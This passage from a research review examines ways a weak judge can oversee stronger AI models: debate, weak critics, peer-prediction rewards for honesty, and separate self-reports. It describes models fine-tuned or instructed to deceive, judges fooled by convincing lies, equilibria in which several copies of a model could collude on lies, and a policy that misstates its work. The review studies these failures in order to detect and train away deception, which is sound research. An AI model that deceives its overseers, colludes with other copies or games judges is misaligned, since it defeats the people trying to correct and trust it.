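The size of the benefit depends on the prompt. A simpler prompt cut the gain in the first row to 7.3 points. Five pairs are also too few to show whether these two conditions matter in themselves or only accompany general ability. In a later version of their post, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), Elasky and colleagues add a mathematics test and instead describe the condition as a minimum capability the judge must have. If that is right, debate doesn't help the weakest judges, which need help most. Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge did benefit, but it was a capable model that the researchers had stopped from reasoning at length, and that restriction may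 be easier to compensate for than a lack of ability.

Elasky and colleagues recommend testing both conditions on problems with known answers before relying on a critic. The test is worth doing and takes few resources, but it measures a critic that hasn't yet trained against the judge. Training can turn a critic that often agrees with good answers into one that almost never does, so a developer would have to repeat the test on later checkpoints.

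### Whether the critic needs training

In Elasky and colleagues' tests, nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message. In the pairs where debate helped, further exchanges left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged. A developer might conclude that an ordinary, untrained critic is enough.

Gould and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment reached a similar result in 2026 by using selection to imitate training. They sampled 50 solutions to each question and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker judge scored each solution paired with each of its critiques. They then calculated how accurate the policy would be if it always submitted the highest-scoring of several solutions, with and without the critic also choosing its most damaging critique. The main tests used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as both policy and critic on 28 questions.

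Without a critic, stronger selection on programming questions raised the judge's approval but lowered accuracy. Adding an untrained critic removed this effect on programs and formal proofs. Also selecting the most damaging critiques made no measurable difference, though the samples were too small to rule out a modest one. Letting the policy reply raised accuracy on programs and puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs, where giving the policy more room to reason worked better than debate.

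Kenton and colleagues found the opposite in preliminary runs, where fixed critics did no better than no critic. The results probably differ because selection only picks among answers the model already writes, one question at a time. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that this can't teach the policy a trick that works on every question, whereas a policy trained for long against a fixed critic can learn what that critic overlooks. In the selection experiment, the judge also gave its verdict without reasoning, and the critics had no private reasoning, so they sometimes listed several false flaws before finding a real one. A fixed critic may therefore be enough for grading a set of answers once, but a long training run probably needs a critic that trains alongside the policy.

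### People and small models as judges

Debate may help people more than it helps small models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued assigned sides of disputes about little-known science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. The researchers arranged for about half of the human judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Among people who read a debate and then judged alone, whatever their starting belief, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy didn't improve among people who instead questioned a single model that argued for one side.

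The debate group's gain is real, but guessing would give 50%, so a policy trained on such verdicts would still receive many wrong rewards.

Among model judges without an implanted belief, reading both sides raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. It lowered the accuracy of Gemma 3, with 4 billion parameters, from 72.3% to 47.5%, which is about chance. One debater always had to defend the false claim, which makes the task harder than judging a critic that may agree. Still, the result shows that a weak judge can do worse with arguments from both sides than with none.

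### Letting the weak model comment instead of judge

The weak model can also be the critic. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a strong model answers a question, a weak model comments on the answer, and the strong model revises it. The weak model gives no verdict and is limited to pointing out that a condition is missing or that a special case needs checking, which it can do without knowing the answer.

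On 60 competition mathematics problems, the weak model alone solved 40% and the strong model alone solved 71.7%. With the weak model's comments, the strong model solved 75%, or two more problems. The study doesn't report how well the strong model would do if it revised its answers without comments, so some of the improvement may come from the second attempt.

To make the improvement last, the researchers trained the strong model to write, without the comments, what it would have written with them. They never used the weak model's opinion as a reward, so training did not reward the strong model for persuading it.

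However, training keeps the weak model's comment only if the revised answer matches an answer key, so a developer can't use the method as it stands on claims that nobody can check. On science questions, average accuracy rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7% but fell to 39.3% after the last round of training, and choosing the best round also requires known answers. On a test of following instructions, the gain was larger, from 61.6% to 68.7%, and lasted better. Neither test measures whether the model believes what it writes.

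## Rewarding honesty without asking the judge to verify the answer

In debate, the weak judge still has to decide whether an answer is right, and rewarding checkable evidence doesn't help when a true claim has none. In peer prediction, the weak model instead predicts one model's answer, first without seeing a second model's answer and then after seeing it. The second model's answer earns reward if it improves the prediction.

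Researchers devised this method to pay people for honest reports that nobody can check, such as product reviews. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) adapted it to language models.

### Scoring an answer by what it predicts

Qiu and colleagues call the weak model the expert, but it can be the weakest model involved, so "predictor" is a clearer name. Scoring an answer takes four steps:

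1. Several models answer the same question separately. One acts as the source, which receives the score, and another acts as the target.
2. The predictor reads the question, along with the target's answers to three earlier questions, and gives a probability for the target's actual answer.
3. The predictor does this again with the source's answers in view as well.
4. The source earns the difference between the two log probabilities.

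score = log Pr(target's answer | source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer)

If the source's answer raises the probability from 0.25 to 0.50, the source earns 0.69 (using natural logarithms). If it lowers the probability from 0.25 to 0.10, the source loses 0.92.

Each model is paired with every other model, once as the source and once as the target. The target earns nothing, but *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) explains that in an earlier version, respondents have the same reason to be honest in both roles because they don't know which one they have.

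The predictor needs to know which answers tend to go together, but doesn't need to know which one is true. In slides about their work, Qiu and colleagues illustrate this with a question from a 1982 American college entrance exam, which asks how many times a circle turns as it rolls once around another circle with three times its radius. The obvious answer is 3, but the correct answer is 4. Someone who knows why it's 4 can often guess that others will say 3, while someone who believes it's 3 has little reason to expect anyone to say 4. The better-informed person therefore makes better predictions, and an observer can notice this without being able to solve the puzzle.

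### When honesty pays best

Suppose the answer to a question is equally likely to be yes or no, and two models each believe the right answer 80% of the time, independently of each other. They then believe the same thing 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A predictor that knows this and expects honesty moves from 50% to 68% for whichever answer the source gives. The source's average score in this invented example depends on what everyone does:

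| What the two models do | What the predictor expects | Source's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Both answer honestly | Honest answers | +0.066 |
| The source guesses, the target is honest | Honest answers | −0.069 |
| The source always lies, the target is honest | Honest answers | −0.205 |
| Both always say "yes" | "Yes" every time | 0 |
| Both always say the opposite of what they believe | Opposite answers | +0.066 |

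As long as the target is honest and the predictor expects honesty, lying costs the source about 0.27 points per question.

Qiu and colleagues prove that this holds generally if all the models share a prior, meaning that they agree in advance on how likely each combination of answers is. It is then an equilibrium for every model to be honest, so no model can expect to gain by changing its behaviour if the others don't change theirs. The theorem defines a model as honest if it reports the answer it privately holds, whether or not that answer is right. This focus on honesty rather than correctness is unusual in work on weak judges.

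This scheme doesn't make honesty the only equilibrium. If both models always say the opposite of what they believe and the predictor knows it, they get the same reward as honest models. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) proves that for any non-trivial scheme of this kind, there are settings where swapping the labels is rewarded at least as much as telling the truth. Kong and Schoenebeck consider such equilibria unnatural because everyone would have to make the same switch. But copies of one policy might coordinate more easily than strangers do, and Qiu and colleagues' theorems cover only a single model that lies, not several that lie together.

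Models can also converge on giving the same answer every time. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) reports that honesty typically isn't the highest-reward equilibrium in the original form of peer prediction. The log score reduces the incentive for a fixed answer by assigning it zero reward, since the predictor already gave the target's answer full probability. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023) proves the same for a related method and says the mechanism by Schoenebeck and Yu, which Qiu and colleagues adapted, also has this property.

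The predictor's incentives are less safe. Qiu and colleagues' full scheme can also reward the predictor, with the sum of the two log probabilities. They state that honesty gives every agent its highest equilibrium payoff, but their proof covers only the models that answer. In the yes-or-no example, the predictor averages −1.32 when the others are honest and 0 when they always say "yes". The experiments avoid this problem because they leave the predictor untrained, but it could arise if a developer trained one model to play every role.

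### When the predictor knows less or the models differ

A shared prior is hard to assume when the predictor is much weaker than the policy. In the puzzle about circles, a predictor with the same prior would account for the fact that models often answer "3" even when another model has found the correct answer, 4. A weak predictor may instead treat "4" as a sign that other models will also answer "4". If this lowers the probability it gives to the target's "3" from 0.50 to 0.25, the source loses 0.69 points for its correct answer. A policy that can predict this loss gets a higher reward by writing "3", even when it has found that the answer is 4.

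Qiu and colleagues relax the assumption in a second theorem, which allows the models' priors to differ. If the pools of answering models and predictors are both large and their priors are drawn independently from the same population, honesty is approximately an equilibrium, meaning that no model can gain more than a small amount ε by lying.

The theorem requires very large pools. Suppose a question has four possible answers, no two models' probabilities for an answer differ by more than a factor of 2.7, and learning one model's answer never changes the probability of another's by more than that factor. To keep what a model can gain by lying below 0.1 with 95% confidence, the formula requires about 1,500 answering models and 1,500 predictors. For free text of up to about 1,000 characters, it requires over a million of each. Smaller pools may also work, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.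 The number of predictions per question also grows in proportion to the number of predictors times the square of the number of answering models.

A large pool of models helps less if the models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. More accurate models gave the same wrong answer more often, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which answered incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%.

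Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, express this as an effective number of judges. If *n* judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, their verdicts carry about as much independent evidence as

*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

judges with unrelated errors. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different developers, the correlation was 0.56, so the three were worth about 1.4. Adding weaker models helped more than adding strong ones. A mixed group of six leading and five small open models had a correlation of 0.19 and was worth 3.8 judges. These models were choosing the better of two responses, so the figures don't transfer exactly to peer prediction. They do suggest that a developer should build a varied pool from models of different strengths, not just from different companies.

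The reward doesn't necessarily favor dishonesty when the models share an error. If every model believes that the capital of West Germany was Berlin, a policy that answers "Berlin" is honest and earns a good score, but the reward can't correct the mistake. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge in their slides that a policy also has no incentive to report information unrelated to anything the other models know. They propose using a large and diverse pool of models, so that a model can never be sure it is the only one that knows something, but they call this a heuristic and say they aren't satisfied with it.

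Answers can also predict one another for reasons unrelated to truth. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested other methods of getting truthful labels from models without an answer key. When researchers asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning more closely than their accuracy. Similarly, if two models share a political slant, one model's answers could help a predictor guess the other's.

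### Retraining a model that had learned to deceive

Qiu and colleagues tested peer prediction as a training reward by damaging a model and then trying to repair it. They used about 37,000 questions from 85 subjects, including mathematics, science, law and general knowledge, and split them in half for training and testing. They rewrote the multiple-choice questions so that models had to answer in their own words, and used the correct answers only to measure accuracy.

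The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers written by a model, which lowered its accuracy. To produce data for repairing it, they had four copies of Llama 3.1 answer questions and instructed one of the copies to deceive. The only predictor was SmolLM, with 135 million parameters and no special training. For each question, they paired a high-scoring answer with a low-scoring one, then trained the damaged model on 120,000 such pairs using DPO.

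This recovered most of the lost accuracy. It also worked better than using pairs chosen by an ordinary judge, whether that judge was the same SmolLM or the 7-billion-parameter Mistral. So a model about one-sixtieth of the policy's size supplied a more useful reward than a judge nearly as large as the policy.

The researchers conclude that peer prediction is robust to optimisation pressure, but their experiment applied little. As in Cundy and Gleave's DPO runs, training never tested the policy's own lies. The pool was also far from the large, varied one in the second theorem. It consisted of four copies of one model and a single predictor, and three of the copies had no instructions to deceive.

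Repairing a model that has recently learned to give false answers is easier than the task most developers face, because the model still has most of the knowledge it needs to give true ones. When Qiu and colleagues applied the same training to models that had not learned to deceive, it seemed to change them little. Because the experiment measured accuracy, it also can't show whether the repaired model was reporting its beliefs.

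*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports small gains with a similar log score. Three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters answered mathematics problems in turn, and the last answer, written with the others in view, served as the reference. Average accuracy rose by 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points on three sets of problems. But the method trained each model less strongly on answers that predicted the reference well, so the gains don't show that rewarding such answers works. The study also measured correctness and didn't test for deception.

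### Detecting lies across a gap in size

Qiu and colleagues also tested how well the scores separate honest answers from deceptive ones without any further training. The answering models were Gemma 2 (2 and 27 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion), and the predictors had between 135 million and 7 billion parameters. In each test, the copies of the model differed only in their instructions. The deceptive copies had to give false but extremely convincing answers, and another step removed any remark that admitted the falsehood.

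An answer counted as deceptive if the copy of the model that gave it had been told to lie, even if the answer happened to be right. An honest copy's mistakes didn't count as deceptive. This comes closer to testing honesty than checking answers against a key does, but the researchers didn't measure what the models believed, and lies told on request may differ from lies learned in training.

For comparison, the same small models acted as ordinary judges and rated each answer from 1 to 10. When the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the judge's size, these ratings were worse than guessing at identifying the honest answers. Training a policy on such ratings could reward deception. Peer prediction improved as the size gap grew, and still worked when the answering model was more than 100 times the predictor's size.

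Qiu and colleagues attribute the difference to how much the predictor needs the source's answer. A strong predictor can often solve the question itself, so the answer changes its prediction little. A weak predictor has to rely on the source, so an honest answer improves its prediction more and a false one worsens it more.

Other research also finds that judges are easy to manipulate. In *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (2026), four model judges matched human ratings well, but manipulating the text raised their scores significantly in 18 to 26 of 30 tests. *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (2025) tried to detect problematic answers that had been altered to escape notice. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, detection with a score based on the information that answers share stayed above 0.70, while detection with judges fell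 to between 0.54 and 0.67.

The advantage of a small predictor doesn't follow a smooth trend, though. In another of Qiu and colleagues' tests, an honest and a deceptive copy of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 answered each question. The table shows how often the honest copy got the higher score. Guessing would give 50%.

| Predictor | Parameters | Honest copy scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM | 0.36B | 78.5% |
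| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B | 80.3% |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5B | 76.9% |
| Qwen2.5 | 3B | 44.3% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7B | 74.1% |
| Mistral | 7B | 67.3% |

The 3B predictor favoured the liar more than half the time, while a predictor more than twice its size did nearly as well as the small ones. A developer therefore can't choose a predictor by size alone and has to test several on questions with known answers, as Qiu and colleagues recommend.

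The choice matters even more when the aim is correctness. In a test with answering models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, the correlation between peer-prediction scores and correct answers was 0.19 with a 0.5B predictor. With a 7B predictor it was −0.16, so wrong answers tended to score higher. When the 7B model was used as an ordinary judge, the correlation was 0.24, higher than with any predictor. A developer whose judge is close to the policy in ability may therefore do better with ordinary judging.

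Results also differ by subject. The correlation between a category's average score and its average accuracy was about 0.8 in mathematics and biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. This is a serious limitation for honesty training, because recalled facts are among the claims that a judge with too little knowledge can't check.

### When most of the models lie

Honest answers to a question tend to resemble one another, so peer prediction might just reward agreement with an honest majority. Qiu and colleagues tested this with answering models from different families and, separately, with equal numbers of honest and deceptive models. Weak predictors still did best. Qiu and colleagues found the same pattern with the policy that Wen and colleagues had trained on shortened stories, although that policy's wrong answers weren't necessarily lies.

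The number of liars in the group still matters. In a group of four Llama 3.1 copies with Mistral as the predictor, a lone deceptive copy scored lower than the honest ones, but deceptive copies scored higher when there were two or three of them. With the much smaller SmolLM as the predictor, a copy generally gained by switching from deception to honesty, even when three of the four were lying.

This could be a problem in GRPO, where all the answers in a group come from the same policy. If the policy already lies most of the time about one kind of claim, its lies may predict each other better than its honest answers do, and training would then reinforce the lies. Adding answers from other models would make this less likely, provided those models don't share the policy's errors.

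### Rewarding a separate self-report

A developer can also have the judge score the main answer as usual, then ask the policy whether it did what the user wanted. The policy earns a separate reward for an accurate report, sometimes called a confession, and reporting a failure doesn't reduce the reward for the original answer.

In the condition *L*(*q* − *f*) > *g*, *g* is what a lie earns before any penalty. If the self-report does not affect the reward for the task, *g* is zero for lies in the self-report. Any penalty is then large enough, as long as the judge catches lies more often than it penalises honest reports.

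A small 2026 experiment tried this with an 8B Qwen3 policy. The policy had to write a paragraph of five sentences, each 12 or 18 words long, and state each sentence's word count in brackets. A 4B Qwen3 model judged the paragraph, and a false count could fool it. The policy then rated its own compliance, sentence by sentence and overall. A program counted the words and rewarded the self-report for accuracy. The task reward trained only the paragraph, and the accuracy reward trained only the self-report.

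The policy hardly improved at the task over 100 training steps. Of the 64 test answers at each checkpoint, about 5% (roughly three) met every word count at the start and 10% (roughly six) at the end. The policy also kept putting the requested number in the brackets whatever the true length, doing so in 95% of answers at the start and 81% at the end. But its self-reports became more accurate, even as the task judge passed slightly more wrong answers.

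The policy's reports remained more accurate when a prompt told it that a reviewer liked confident answers or that failed answers would count against it. But when the prompt told it to claim full compliance regardless of the truth, only about 3% of its reports on failed answers were honest.

Many of the inaccurate self-reports seem to have been mistakes. Most of the errors disappeared when the experimenter made models number every word before reporting, which suggests that the models had failed to check their work rather than hidden what they knew. The policy also gave false word counts before training, perhaps because it misunderstood the instruction, so the experiment didn't show a model learning to cheat and then admitting it.

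The weak model in the experiment graded only the paragraph. A program graded the self-reports and could count the words exactly, so the experiment doesn't test a weak judge of honesty either. If a policy reports that it checked a treaty's date in two reliable sources, and the judge can't see whether it did, *q* may be no higher than *f*. A separate reward then gives the policy no more reason to admit that it made up the date than to repeat the lie.
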